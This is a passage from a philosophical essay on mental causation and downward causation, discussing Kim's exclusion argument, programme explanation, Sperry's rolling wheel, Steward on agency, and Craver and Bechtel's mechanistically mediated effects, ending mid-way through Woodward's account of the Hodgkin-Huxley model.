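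Sungsu Kim (2000), in *Supervenience and causation*, raises a different problem, which applies to accounts on which causes make their effects more probable. If a mental property's base causes something, we can infer that the mental property does too only if a further condition holds, and supervenience doesn't guarantee that condition. Suppose that all eight states of the three neurons from earlier are equally likely, and that someone winces with probability 0.9 in state 110, 0.1 in each of the other three states where M holds, and 0.5 in the four states where it doesn't. State 110 makes a wince much more likely. But the average probability of a wince when M holds is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 when it doesn't, so M makes a wince less likely.

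By 1998 Jaegwon Kim had concluded that supervenient causes have only what he called informational relevance. On this view, we learn from a mention of the woman's pain that some suitable neural state was at work, much as smoke indicates a fire. Demeter quotes Kim's remark that accepting anything weaker than a real causal connection would "merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation".

### Programme explanation

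Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit thought that higher-level properties could explain effects without producing them. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks because the water inside it is boiling. The crack occurs when a particular molecule happens to strike the glass with enough momentum to break a bond. The water's temperature exerts no additional force, but it ensures that some molecule will strike hard enough, so the flask would have cracked even if that one had missed.

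Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programmes for* the cracking, as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics then produce. In their terms, the molecule's momentum is causally *efficacious* and the temperature is causally *relevant*. An explanation that cites the temperature conveys that many other molecular paths would have led to the same result, which a description of the molecule's actual path leaves out. Similarly, the woman's pain might ensure that she is in some neural state that will get her to the freezer.

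Kim wrote that programme explanation "does not substantially differ from" his old model, and Jackson agreed. Demeter thinks both were mistaken. Kim held that an event cannot have two complete and independent explanations, so he saw the higher-level explanation as a poor substitute for the full physical one. Jackson and Pettit hold that both can be good explanations, and they illustrate this with Hilary Putnam's square peg. The paths open to the peg's atoms explain why it won't go through the round hole, and so does its shape, but this doesn't mean that two separate causes each stop the peg.

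Demeter also notes that Jackson and Pettit allow efficacy to be relative. A neural property can be efficacious compared with a mental one but only programme for its effects compared with a chemical one. Kim's model, by contrast, seems to require a bottom level where the real causation takes place.

Demeter is right that the two accounts differ about explanation, but they differ much less about what the pain does. In both, the neurons produce the effect, so anyone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect will find pain as idle in Jackson and Pettit's account as in Kim's. Programme explanation is more attractive to someone who thinks that an effect need only depend on its cause. It gives a reason to include the temperature in the explanation and leave out the odd number of molecules in the left half of the flask, since the odd number ensures nothing about the glass.

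### Levels and orders

Kim eventually decided that the comparison with wholes and parts confuses composition, which relates different objects, such as a table and its atoms, with realization, which relates two properties of a single object. He therefore distinguished *levels*, which rank objects from particles up to cells and animals, from *orders*, which rank the properties of one object.

In Kim's terminology, a second-order property is the property of having some property that meets a certain condition. Gozzano repeats Kim's example of being a primary colour, which is the property of having a colour that can produce the whole visible spectrum when mixed with certain others. Red meets the condition, so something can have the second-order property by being red. Many functionalists define pain in a similar way, as having some property that injuries cause and that in turn causes wincing and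 avoidance. For the woman with the sprained ankle, that property might be having certain neurons fire. Since the pain and the property that realizes it both belong to her, they are at the same level.

Wholes have causal powers that their individual parts lack. A ten-kilogram table, for example, can dent a carpet, which none of its atoms could do alone. But red paint gains no new power from the fact that red is a primary colour. On Kim's *causal inheritance principle*, the same is true of the mind, where a mental property has no causal powers on any given occasion beyond those of the property that realizes it. If Kim is right, the wheel's effect on the flower is poor evidence about what pain can cause, because the wheel can do things that none of its molecules can do, while pain adds no causal powers to those of the neural firing that realizes it.

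Gozzano objects that Kim cannot separate realization from composition so sharply. The woman has the property of *having neurons that fire* only because her neurons fire, so a property of the whole must supervene on properties of its parts after all.

We also have to study the parts to find out which physical states fill which roles. Gozzano describes a disc hinged inside a ring. If the disc is a valve in an engine, closing it stops the engine, but if it is wired into an electrical circuit, closing it turns the circuit on. We need a theory of the system that contains the disc to know which role the closed position fills, and a theory of how neurons work together to know what fills the role of pain.

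Gozzano has a good point, but the analogy still fails. Getting from the neurons to the pain takes two steps. The first goes from the neurons' firing to the woman's having neurons that fire, and the wheel is a fair model of this step. The second goes from her having that property to her being in pain, and this step was the original puzzle. The corresponding step for a gas is not puzzling, because being at 330 kelvin plausibly just is having molecules with a certain average energy.

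Gozzano recommends a similar identification for the mind, with pain being whatever first-order property fills the role. The woman's pain then has all the effects of her neural property, because it is that property. But an octopus in pain would have a different property, and we would need another account of what the two have in common. Gozzano also warns that once supervenience holds between levels, Kim's case against mental causes threatens large-scale causes in general. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether their causal powers would all drain into the bottom level of physics.

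### Deriving a temperature and deriving a pain

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that individual molecules don't have temperatures, just as individual neurons don't have mental characteristics. We can explain how a gas has a temperature when its molecules don't, because temperature is a matter of their average energy, which anyone who knows their masses and speeds can calculate. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how a sprained ankle feels from the firing of neurons.

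Kim's general method for explaining a higher-level property was to define it by its causal role, find out what fills that role, and explain how it does so. Biologists, for example, first thought of a gene as whatever passes on inherited traits, then found that DNA does this, and worked out how. The method also explains much about pain, including why injured people limp and look for ice, but it seems to leave out how pain feels. Kim later concluded that we can define beliefs and desires by their causal roles, but not the felt quality of a sensation.

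Saul Kripke gave a reason to think that pain differs from heat in this respect. According to Kripke, when we seem to imagine molecules moving in just this way without heat, we are really imagining the motion without the *sensation* that heat usually gives us. That is certainly possible, since there could have been hot gases with nobody around to feel them. We cannot explain away the apparent possibility of neurons firing without pain in the same way, because there is no difference between pain and the feeling of pain.

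Physicalists can reasonably reply that in 1700 nobody could derive a gas's temperature from its molecules either, and that our failure with pain may be due to the limits of our concepts or our neuroscience. The failure therefore does not prove dualism. But it does weaken the analogy, because our confidence that temperature acts through molecules comes largely from being able to do the calculation. Without a similar calculation for pain, we cannot tell whether pain consists in the activity of neurons, as temperature consists in the motion of molecules, or is a separate effect of that activity, as smoke is of fire.

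### Thoughts with a base outside the thinker

Unlike a wheel's parts, which are all in the wheel, the physical base of a thought may lie partly outside the thinker. If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, the base of a thought about water includes the liquid in the thinker's rivers and lakes, so her parts do not determine everything she thinks.

Whether a coin is genuine, like who made a painting, depends on more than its parts. But such features are not promising examples of causes. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, so it would also accept a counterfeit that matched them. We could include the surroundings in the whole, but the thought belongs to the thinker, not to the thinker and the lakes together.

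According to Demeter, Kim dealt with this by confining psychological explanation to what he called narrow content, the part of a thought's content that depends only on the thinker's internal state. On that view, two internally identical people will respond to the same stimulus in the same way, even if the liquid in their lakes is different. Jackson and Pettit wanted to keep the ordinary thought in the explanation, and this problem first led them to programme explanation. A person's belief that there is water in the glass ensures that she has some internal state that will move her arm, even though the belief also depends on things outside her.

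Demeter concludes that programme explanation requires global supervenience. That seems more than Jackson and Pettit need, since a limited region like those Horgan proposed would do just as well.

Demeter also suggests that a belief and a neural state can both be causes because each changes the probability of the effect by a different amount. Whether this works depends on the effect. The woman who sees a lemon and the woman who hallucinates one are equally likely to start reaching, since their brains are alike, but the one who sees a lemon is much more likely to end up holding one. Outside circumstances can therefore help explain what someone achieves even when they don't affect how her muscles begin to move.

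### Hornsby on sums of events

The comparison also assumes that small events add up to larger ones. A battle consists of charges, volleys and retreats, and a physicalist might suppose that a decision similarly consists of neurons firing. Jennifer Hornsby questioned this in the 1980s. To identify a decision with a sum of neural events, a physicalist needs some principle on which those events make up a further event, and Hornsby doubted that we have good reason to accept a principle permissive enough to allow this. If any events at all have a sum, then a sneeze in Leeds and a landslide in Peru make up a single event, and it is hard to say what that event could cause.

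It is also unclear which neural events to include. When a woman decides to phone her sister, some of the neurons firing in her brain are keeping her upright or registering the hum of the fridge. If we add one more neuron, or start a millisecond earlier, we get a different sum of events with almost the same causes and effects. A physicalist can answer that clouds have vague boundaries too, and we do not doubt that they consist of droplets. This answers the worry about boundaries well, but it does less to answer Hornsby's main doubt, because we have plenty of independent evidence that droplets make up clouds, whereas the physicalist still has to show that neural events make up decisions.

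Hornsby preferred to think of a decision as an event in a person's life, which we explain by her reasons, and to use neurons to explain how her body works. This view still has a whole with parts, but the whole is the person rather than her decision. When she picks up a phone, the nerves and muscles involved are parts of her.

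## Wholes that act on their own parts

If the whole is the person, as Hornsby suggests, then someone who picks up a phone makes some of her own parts move, whereas a wheel that crushes a flower acts on something outside itself. Philosophers call causation from a higher level to a lower one *downward causation*, and a whole's effect on its own parts is the most controversial kind.

### Sperry's wheel

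At a conference in 1964, the neurophysiologist John Eccles asked why we have to be conscious at all, when the activity of neurons could in principle explain everything we do. Roger Sperry, at the California Institute of Technology, had begun to think that conscious states help to control the brain. In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry (1980) recalls that neuroscientists still considered this view heresy.

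In a 1969 paper, Sperry gave an example that became a favourite. A wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms and molecules along whether or not they "happen to like it", and an eddy in a stream does the same to drops of water. Sperry thought that a train of thought carries nerve impulses along in a similar way, because the overall properties of the brain process determine when and where individual neurons fire. Control also runs upwards, since the neurons together determine those overall properties.

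Sperry used a television set as an example in the classroom. Someone who understood electronics completely could build and repair the set, but would be no closer to knowing why Mary struck John on channel 4. Yet the programme controls the flow of electrons to the screen at every instant. Sperry admitted that the comparison has limits, since a television's programmes come from a studio and the brain largely creates its own.

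Sperry called his view mentalism, meaning that conscious experiences are causes in their own right and that we need them to explain behaviour. But he rejected dualism, because he thought that no experience could exist apart from a working brain. He also denied that mental forces break or interrupt any law of physiology. In 1991 he still insisted, in a passage Hodgson quotes in *Downward Causation*, that higher-level phenomena "do not disrupt or intervene in" the causal relations below them. He was a determinist, except about quantum events, which he considered irrelevant. He thought that the same parts, put together in the same way under the same conditions, would always produce the same new properties.

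All of that is compatible with ordinary physics. Sperry went further and held that mental states interact by their own laws, which are not reducible to the laws of neurophysiology. He held this because a whole's causal properties depend largely on the spacing and timing of its parts, which the laws for the parts leave out. His 1991 paper, *In defense of mentalism and emergent interaction*, therefore posits a form of causation that adds control from the top to the usual determination from below.

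The claim about spacing and timing seems wrong. The pull between two masses depends on the distance between them, and whether a neuron fires can depend on whether two signals reach it together. The laws do not specify which arrangement the parts will be in, but an arrangement of neurons is still a fact about neurons. If that arrangement and the laws determine what each neuron does next, and consciousness never disturbs the process, it is hard to see how consciousness controls the neurons.

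### Kim's reply

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, doesn't object to downward causation as such. A one-kilogram vase falling from a window scatters air molecules. It can do this because of the mass of the whole vase, just as a table can dent a carpet because of the mass of the whole table.

Sperry wanted the vase to act on its own molecules as well. Kim doubted that a whole could do this at the same moment that those molecules make it what it is, because that looks circular. But he found it harmless and "rather unremarkable" for a whole to affect its parts later. If he walked to the kitchen for a drink, ten seconds later all his limbs and organs would be there too. A wheel's rolling now can likewise cause one of its molecules to be further down the hill in a moment, since the molecule's later position is no part of what makes the wheel roll now. This kind of causation is also a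 poor model for pain, because the wheel and its molecules have the same kind of property, motion, whereas pain seems quite unlike anything that a single neuron has.

Sperry thought that mental properties are *emergent*, meaning they arise from the arrangement of a system's parts but cannot be explained in terms of those parts. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, points out that an emergent property must still supervene on its base. If the same neural state sometimes came with pain and sometimes did not, we would have no reason to say that pain emerged from that state rather than another. But if the base guarantees the emergent property, Kim asks, why can't the base replace that property as the cause of whatever the property seems to cause? This question is the core of Kim's wider argument that physical causes exclude mental ones.

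In *Action as Downward Causation*, Steward (2017) puts Kim's question in terms of the wheel. The molecules and the bonds between them produce the wheel's shape, so any effect the shape seems to have is really caused by molecules arranged as a wheel.

Some elementary mechanics shows why this is plausible. Suppose a wheel of radius *R* rolls at a steady speed *v* without slipping. Take a molecule at distance *r* from the hub that starts directly below it. After time *t*, its distance along the slope and its height above the slope are:

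*x* = *vt* − *r* sin(*vt*/*R*)

*y* = *R* − *r* cos(*vt*/*R*)

These equations include nothing about what the molecule is made of or what its neighbours are doing. Anyone who knows the size and speed of the wheel can work out the path of every molecule in it, which makes Sperry's example persuasive. But a molecule follows this curved path only if something keeps pulling it towards the hub. If the wheel has a radius of half a metre and rolls at three metres per second, a molecule at the rim needs an inward force of *mv*²/*R*, or about 1.8 times its own weight. That force comes from the molecule's neighbours and from gravity, and the wheel as a whole exerts no further force.

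The wheel can still have effects despite Kim's question, because he allowed that a higher-level property keeps its effects if we can reduce it to its base. He wrote that an eddy is "nothing but" water molecules moving in a certain pattern, and we can say the same of a rolling wheel. When the wheel's molecules move a neighbouring molecule, the wheel moves it too, because the wheel and its molecules are the same cause described in two ways. *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss* quotes a similar remark by the philosopher John Heil. He says that explaining the particles' motion by the wheel's rolling appeals to the wheel's "complex interactive nature all at once". For Heil, this introduces no new kind of causation from whole to part.

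A rolling wheel can move its molecules because its rolling is nothing over and above what they do together. Sperry held that mental properties are irreducible, so he could not say the same of a conscious state and its neurons. His wheel example therefore does not fully support his account of mental causation.

### Steward on how wheels come to exist

Helen Steward thinks that Kim's question has an answer. She approaches it as a philosopher of action who wants to know how an animal can move its own body, and her argument begins with the wheel:

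1. Once molecules form a wheel, the wheel's effects follow, and they supervene on the arrangement of the molecules.
2. But molecules do not tend to arrange themselves into wheels. Someone with the right skills and intentions has to come together with tools and materials, and a great many events then have to happen in the right order.
3. A full causal account of how these molecules travel through the world must include how they came to form a wheel.
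4. If we describe everything at the level of molecules, we cannot understand why so many separate events fitted together. For that, we need to mention people with plans.
5. The molecular arrangement therefore cannot displace the wheel as a cause. The arrangement came about only because it makes up a wheel, and a wheel is what the wheelwright wanted.

To see the force of the fourth step, suppose that making a wheel takes ten events, each with a one in ten chance of happening at the right moment. If they are independent, the chance of all ten doing so is one in ten billion. But if somebody has decided to make a wheel, that decision makes all ten likely to happen together, which would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence.

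Steward argues that this holds for natural objects as well as manufactured ones like Sperry's. Her example is a boulder that falls from a cliff into the sea and grows rounder over the years as the waves dash it against the rocks. Nobody intends this, but how the boulder wears depends partly on its original shape and on the shape of what it hits, and its wear determines which molecules it loses. She concedes that this is downward causation only in a "thin" sense, and that it does not undermine determinism.

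Steward finds better examples in living things. An animal's cells form tissues, its tissues form organs, and its organs belong to systems that work together for the good of the whole animal. To explain why certain processes occur together in a cell, we often have to mention what the tissue or the animal needs. She thinks action belongs at the top of this hierarchy, as the power some animals have to organize their own subsystems.

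In Steward's example, a woman is swimming lengths of a pool. Her arms and legs have to move in time with each other, and she has to breathe in when her head is above the water. With practice, most of this becomes habitual. But habit cannot determine in advance when she should overtake a slower swimmer, or whether she should stop and say hello to a friend. If the fire alarm goes off, she has to understand what it means and get out. Steward concludes that something must coordinate the swimmer's subsystems on the spot, and that the swimmer herself does so.

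### Control instead of a first push

Steward thinks a dilemma arises if we picture the swimmer starting a chain of events in her brain, which then moves her arms. Neurons in her motor cortex must fire before her arm moves, so we can ask how she makes them fire. If she does it through earlier neural activity, we can ask the same question about that activity, and so on. The series could end with a push from an immaterial self, but Steward rejects this as dualism. Otherwise, we must at some point say that neural activity is part of the swimmer's moving her arm and not something she first had to bring about.

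But if the swimmer's action consists of neurons affecting other neurons, it may seem that her parts produce the action without her. Steward's solution is that the swimmer contributes by controlling these processes as they happen. She organizes what her neurons and muscles do throughout the stroke, so she does not have to do anything before the first neuron fires.

In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward (2014) distinguishes two threats to this kind of control: the past may settle everything an animal will do, or the animal's small parts may settle what the whole animal does. Random events among the parts would remove only the first threat, since the swimmer would have no more control over random neurons than over predictable ones. Steward therefore needs wholes that act on their parts, as well as laws that leave some things open.

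### What the wheelwright explains

The trouble with Steward's history is that the wheelwright arranges the wheel's parts rather than his own, and he does most of his work before there is any wheel to act on its molecules. Suppose that a landslide produced a wheel exactly like his, molecule for molecule. If we released both wheels on the same slope, they would roll in the same way and carry their molecules along the same paths. The wheelwright's work explains why there is a wheel on the hill, but Kim was asking what the wheel adds to its molecules once it is there.

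The boulder is a better case, because its own shape affects what later happens to it. But Kim accepts this delayed kind of causation, and the boulder's molecules may account for the effect equally well. A corner of the boulder wears away quickly because the molecules there stick out and hit the rocks more often, and whether they stick out depends on their position relative to the other molecules.

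If physics covers everything that particles do, a physicist could in principle retell the wheelwright's history in the same way, by starting with every particle in the workshop, including those in the wheelwright, and calculating that a wheel would result. Steward doubts that the laws of physics cover the actions of animals. Even if they do, the calculation would not show that the wheelwright would still have made a wheel if the wood had been a little harder or the hammer had been on the other bench. His plan explains this because he would have adjusted what he did to carry it out. Similarly, the temperature in Jackson and Pettit's flask explains why the glass would have cracked even without the particular molecule that cracked it.

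Steward therefore has a good case that we need large-scale explanations, but she hasn't shown that a large-scale cause does anything beyond what its parts do. The decision to make a wheel explains why ten unlikely events occurred together, and Steward has shown that such a coincidence needs a common cause. But if the decision supervenes on the wheelwright's neural state, that state also made all ten events likely.

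The swimmer example avoids the problem about history because the swimmer controls her limbs as she swims. But coordination alone does not require a whole to act on its parts. A washing machine coordinates filling, heating and spinning, and we naturally explain this by saying that one part controls the others. Perhaps some parts of the swimmer's nervous system coordinate the rest in the same way. Steward's answer depends on her view that an animal, unlike a machine, *settles* what will happen, which it can do only if nothing has already settled it. In 2014 she called her book's account of top-down causation "very far from being the last word".

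### Beebee's whirlpool

That book, *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), made a stronger claim, that wholes can act on their parts only if the state of the parts at one moment does not necessitate their state at the next. Steward denies this necessitation but accepts supervenience, and the two positions are compatible. In the three-neuron example, having neurons 1 and 2 on guarantees that the higher-level state M holds now, but it doesn't guarantee which neurons will be on a moment later.

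Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, questions whether the second guarantee is a threat. Even if the state of Jane's neurons is enough to make her take a beer from the fridge, her wanting a beer might also be a cause. Several philosophers have defended accounts of causation that allow this without any gap in the physical laws. Steward would need a reason to think that all these accounts fail.

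Beebee also finds an answer in Steward's own work. A car demolishes a wall, and someone objects that the car did nothing, since what mattered was that an object of that size hit the wall at that speed. Steward replies that the car and this fact are causes of different types, so they do not compete. The car is a "mover", a thing that acts, and the fact is a "matterer", a fact that makes a difference. Beebee asks why the same reply wouldn't work for Jane, who could be the mover even if facts about her neurons were enough to guarantee her movement.

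Steward might answer that Jane is an agent and that agents have to settle things, but this wouldn't cover wheels and whirlpools, which don't settle anything and which Steward also counts as examples of top-down causation. Beebee imagines a whirlpool too remote for any animal to interfere with, whose water molecules follow deterministic laws. If whirlpools ever act on their molecules, this one surely does, since it would be strange if its powers depended on whether an animal could interfere with it.

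This seems right about wheels and whirlpools, and it fits Steward's later remark that the boulder example is compatible with determinism. Agents are a harder case, because if Steward is right that to act is to settle something that was still open, an agent needs gaps even if a whirlpool does not. But then the argument for gaps rests entirely on her account of action, and not on the wheel example.

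Beebee also notes that Steward thinks the laws do not even fix how likely an animal is to act in a certain way, whereas her account of top-down causation seems to require only that they don't make one outcome certain. Laws that gave each outcome a definite probability would satisfy that account. Beebee grants that her criticisms matter less to someone who doubts from the start that deterministic or probabilistic laws cover everything, since Steward's view threatens no settled belief of theirs.

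### Rigato's undetermined brain

In *Agent-Causation and supervenience*, Joana Rigato sides with Steward about determinism. She defends *agent causation*, the view that a person, rather than events inside her, causes her free actions. Rigato compares an atom in the brain to a speck of dust in a fluid. If the laws are deterministic, the particles around the speck fix where it goes, and any influence from the fluid as a whole is only apparent. So she gives up determinism, along with causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

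Rigato keeps supervenience because the success of neuroscience gives us good reason to think that no mental change comes without a change in the brain. In her account, a brain state leaves several futures open at the quantum level, and the conscious self determines which of them becomes actual. Brain processes then amplify the tiny difference. She places the self's direct action at the quantum level because she thinks each level of matter fixes the one above it, so a change at any other level would have to begin there.

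Suppose that, in the three-neuron example, state 110 leads to 111 half the time and to 100 the other half. M continues in the first case and stops in the second. Supervenience holds either way, because each new state of the neurons fixes whether M occurs. Rigato is therefore right that supervenience and downward causation can be compatible if the future is not determined.

But it is hard to say what the self contributes. If state 110 occurs a thousand times, the laws predict that M will continue about 500 times, give or take about 16. If the self prefers M to continue and M continues 900 times, the laws have the wrong probabilities for brains. If M continues only about 500 times, the self's preference seems to make no difference. Rigato mentions that the self might influence the probabilities, which suggests that the laws are wrong about brains. No experiment has yet found brains departing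 from quantum probabilities in this way.

Supervenience itself raises a second problem. It requires the person's conscious state to be the same whenever her neurons are in state 110. So if M continues on Monday and stops on Tuesday, nothing in her conscious state just beforehand can explain why she chose differently. Rigato can say that choosing is a basic power of the self, but then choosing looks a lot like chance.

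Her proposal also abandons the comparison with wholes and parts. She says the brain and the conscious mind are certainly not related as whole and part, and she describes the self as an emergent part of the organism that acts on the body, a relation that Sperry's wheel does not illustrate.

### Kistler on rubies

Max Kistler accepts reduction but still argues that wholes have effects. In *The Material Mind* (2025), he discusses a ruby, which is red although the aluminium, oxygen and chromium in it are not. Earlier emergentists thought that nobody could deduce the properties of a chemical compound from those of its atoms, but physicists have since done so in many cases using quantum physics. Kistler concludes that the emergentists' requirement for emergence was too strict. A property can be new in the sense that only the whole system has it, even if physicists can explain why.

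Kistler discusses a principle, which he traces to Plato, that whatever is real can have effects and whatever has effects is real. He sees no reason to deny that the properties of things made of atoms are as real as those of the atoms. In his view, then, a system's properties add to the efficacy of its parts' properties.

The word "add" could mean two things here. A ruby crystal adds something to its atoms taken separately, because it filters white light in a way that the scattered atoms would not. But if physics explains the colour, the crystal adds nothing to what those atoms do when they are arranged as a ruby. Kim could accept both statements, since he said much the same about the mass of the vase. He and Kistler disagree mainly about what reduction does to a property. Kim thought that a property reduced to a lower level belongs to that level, while Kistler thinks it remains a property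 of the whole.

This disagreement matters less for mental causation than it might seem. If neuroscientists could explain pain as physicists explain the colour of a ruby, Kim and Kistler could both say that the woman's pain caused her to go to the freezer. Sperry would have rejected such an explanation of pain, because he thought that an experience was more than it could capture.

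## The objection that composition is not causation

Sperry and Steward both thought that a whole can act on its own parts. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, object that a whole and its parts are too closely related for either to cause the other. They borrow an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who noticed a mistake in the *Betty Crocker Cookbook*. The book correctly explains that a microwave oven speeds up the molecules in food, but adds that the molecules rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat is the faster motion, not something the motion produces. Someone who says that a wheel's rolling makes its molecules move may be making the same mistake, with the whole as the cause instead of the parts.

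Craver and Bechtel's objection applies only to causation between levels. For them, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of some mechanism in it, as a rod cell is a working part of the eye. A virus that kills a general is much smaller than she is, but it is not one of her parts, so they see no puzzle about how it kills her. They also assume, without argument, that wholes affect other things, as when a wheel crushes a flower.

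### Transmission and overlap

One argument relies on theories that require a cause to pass something to its effect. For Wesley Salmon this was a mark, and for Phil Dowe it is a conserved quantity such as energy or charge. A whole never comes into contact with its parts to pass them anything, because it is already where they are. The charge of an ion inside a rod cell already counts towards the cell's charge, so the ion does not pass its charge to the cell.

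This argument is only as strong as the theories it relies on. Craver and Bechtel admit that few philosophers accept these theories, and Kroedel's example of the pillar counts against them.

A better argument comes from David Lewis, who required causes and effects to be distinct, meaning that they must not overlap and neither may imply the other. Saying a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half, and speaking does not cause speaking loudly. Craver and Bechtel apply this to the eye. When light reaches a rod cell, a pigment called rhodopsin changes shape. This change causes the cell's later electrical signal, but it doesn't cause the eye to convert light into nerve signals, because it is a stage of that conversion.

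Lewis's requirement matters even to people who think that dependence is enough for causation. If a speaker had not said the first half of a sentence, she would not have said the whole sentence. Without some rule against overlap, her saying the first half would count as a cause of her saying the whole, and any event would be caused by each part it could not have happened without.

### Kim on the same moment and a later one

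Kim's suspicion that whole-to-part causation is circular rests on the principle, set out in *Making Sense of Emergence*, that a thing can use the powers a property gives it only if it already has that property. Suppose the three neurons from earlier are in state 110, so that the higher-level state M holds because neurons 1 and 2 are on. If M switched neuron 1 on at that very moment, neuron 1 would not already be on when M acted. But with only neuron 2 on, M would not hold and so could not act.

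Kim admits that someone could reject the principle and accept causes that depend on each other at the same moment. Two playing cards that lean together and keep each other up don't clearly show this, since they are standing now partly because they were standing a moment ago. The cards also differ from M because neither card is part of the other, while M would have to bring about part of what it consists in.

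The circularity disappears if the effect comes later than the cause. Kim explains this by treating a lasting thing as a series of stages. The stage of neuron 1 a tenth of a second from now is not part of the brain as it is now, so the present state of the brain can affect that later stage without affecting any part of itself.

Kim treats pain the same way. A pain cannot cause the C-fibre firing that it depends on at that moment, but the argument about circles does not rule out the pain causing C-fibres to fire, or muscles to tighten, a moment later. Kim still thought that the pain's neural base would exclude it as a cause, but that problem concerns competition between causes, not the relation of wholes to parts. Kim later wrote that emergentism needs downward causation but cannot accommodate it.

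Craver and Bechtel's further worry about delayed effects is that causes usually work in one direction. The height of the sun affects the length of a shadow, but changing the shadow's length does not move the sun. By contrast, if a whole or its parts affect the other, the effect runs both ways.

This doesn't seem a good reason to reject delayed effects. A heater warms a room, and the warmth then makes a thermostat switch off the heater. The heater and the room affect each other, but each cause comes before its effect. M could similarly affect neuron 1, which could then affect M. The worry is more serious when the whole and the part change at the same moment, because we then can't use timing to tell which is the cause.

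Craver and Bechtel concede that none of their arguments is decisive, since someone could adjust the concept of causation to avoid them all. They see no need to adjust it if we can describe the same cases without causes that cross levels.

### Mechanistically mediated effects

To describe such cases, Craver and Bechtel combine two relations. Causation connects things at the same level, and composition connects one level with another. They call the result a *mechanistically mediated effect*. In a rod cell, the causes run as follows:

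1. Rhodopsin absorbs light and changes shape.
2. The altered rhodopsin activates G-proteins, which activate an enzyme.
3. The enzyme converts a small molecule, cyclic GMP, into a different form, so the concentration of cyclic GMP falls.
4. The fall makes sodium channels in the cell's membrane close.
5. Less positive charge flows into the cell, so its inside becomes more negative. This is the rod's electrical signal.

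Each step causes the next. Together with similar events in other cells, the five steps make up the eye's conversion of light into nerve signals. They do not cause the conversion, because it is not a further step that follows them.

A heart attack can kill a general in a similar way. Her heart stops supplying her tissues with oxygen, the tissues stop working, and once enough have stopped, she is dead. Craver and Bechtel remark that an assassin who charged for ending her bodily functions and then charged extra for her death would be cheating the client.

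They treat apparent downward causation in the same way. When a man called Hal starts to play tennis, his muscle cells start using more glucose, and it is natural to say that they do so because he is playing. But in their account, every cause is one part of Hal affecting another. Part of what it is for Hal to serve is for nerve signals to reach his muscles. These signals make the muscle cells break down ATP, a molecule that supplies the energy for contraction, into ADP. The extra ADP allows a late step in the processing of glucose to go ahead, which allows the earlier steps to go ahead, so the cells process more glucose.

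The use of glucose is part of playing tennis, so by Lewis's standard the whole match cannot cause it. But the nerve signals come before the chemical changes and do not overlap with them, so the signals can cause the changes. "Because he started to play tennis" is a good answer to a question about Hal's cells since it refers to an early part of the match that affects a later part.

Sperry's wheel is a simpler case, and Craver and Bechtel have a similar one in which a man pushes a cart of hot dogs to a street corner. The hot dogs arrive because the cart does, but moving the cart and moving the hot dogs are the same act. Hal's cells, unlike the hot dogs, change what they are doing. If thoughts have effects within the brain, they are probably more like the tennis case than the cart case.

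### Experiments on wholes

Neuroscientists often change what a whole person is doing and observe what happens in her brain. They might ask volunteers to memorize a list of words and use a scanner to see where blood flow increases. They also do the reverse, damaging or stimulating part of the brain and observing what the person or animal can then do. A plain correlation can be useful too. Biologists found that cells with more microsomes (small structures in the cell) secreted more chemical products, which was a clue that microsomes help to make proteins. The number of mitochondria did not correlate with secretion.

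Studies like these have the same form as ordinary tests of causation, in which we vary one thing and see whether another varies with it. Craver and Bechtel think this similarity is why people are so tempted to say that the whole causes changes in its parts. But most tests of causation work in only one direction. Changing the weather changes a barometer's reading, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Experiments on mechanisms work in both directions, which Craver and Bechtel explain by composition. A change in the whole is always a change in at least some of its parts, and a change in the working parts shows up as a change in the whole.

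This is a good explanation of the scanner experiment, but the two-way pattern does not prove that it is the right one. A heater and a room with a thermostat would also give two-way results, though neither is part of the other.

### Woodward on the voltage of a nerve cell

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends downward causation but grants much of the objection. He agrees that many of the critics' examples of wholes acting on their parts make no sense. He thinks this is partly because wheels and molecules are *things*, whereas causes and effects are *variables*. A variable is a quantity or condition that can take different values, such as an object's speed or whether a neuron is on or off. Roughly, one variable causes another if an intervention that changes the first would regularly change the second. A variable of a whole might therefore affect a variable of one of its parts.

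His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. A nerve cell has a voltage *V* across its membrane, and the membrane contains channels that let sodium and potassium ions through. The *conductance* of the channels, written *g*, measures how easily the ions pass. When no current comes from outside the cell, the voltage changes as follows:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = −(*I*<sub>Na</sub> + *I*<sub>K</sub> + *I*<sub>leak</sub>)

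*I*<sub>K</sub> = *g*<sub>K</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, each *I* is a current, and *E*<sub>K</sub> is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. The sodium current follows an equation like the one for potassium. The conductances therefore affect the voltage. The voltage also affects the conductances, because its value at each moment determines how fast they are changing. Since the channels take time to respond, the voltage now affects the conductances a little later, and those affect the voltage after that, so the influence doesn't form the kind of circle that worried Kim.

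Hodgkin and Huxley tested this with a *voltage clamp*, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value whatever the channels do. With the clamp on, the channels cannot affect the voltage, so any regular response in the channels must be due to the voltage. The conductances responded as the model predicts. Researchers can also alter the channels directly to test the influence in the other direction. Woodward points out that Craver's proposed test for composition is based on whether each of two things changes when we change the other. The voltage and the conductances seem to pass that test, though Woodward thinks their relation is causal and not one of composition.

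Woodward replaces Lewis's ban on overlap with a condition he calls *independent fixability*. A set of variables satisfies it if every combination of their values is possible, meaning roughly that logic, mathematics, the meanings of words and the structure of the system don't rule it out. The voltage and the conductances satisfy this condition, but saying hello and saying hello loudly don't, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello.

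We have to be careful about which variables we include. M and neuron 1 pass by themselves, because all four combinations occur:

| State of the neurons | Is neuron 1 on? | Does M hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 011 | No | Yes |
| 100 | Yes | No |
| 000 | No | No |

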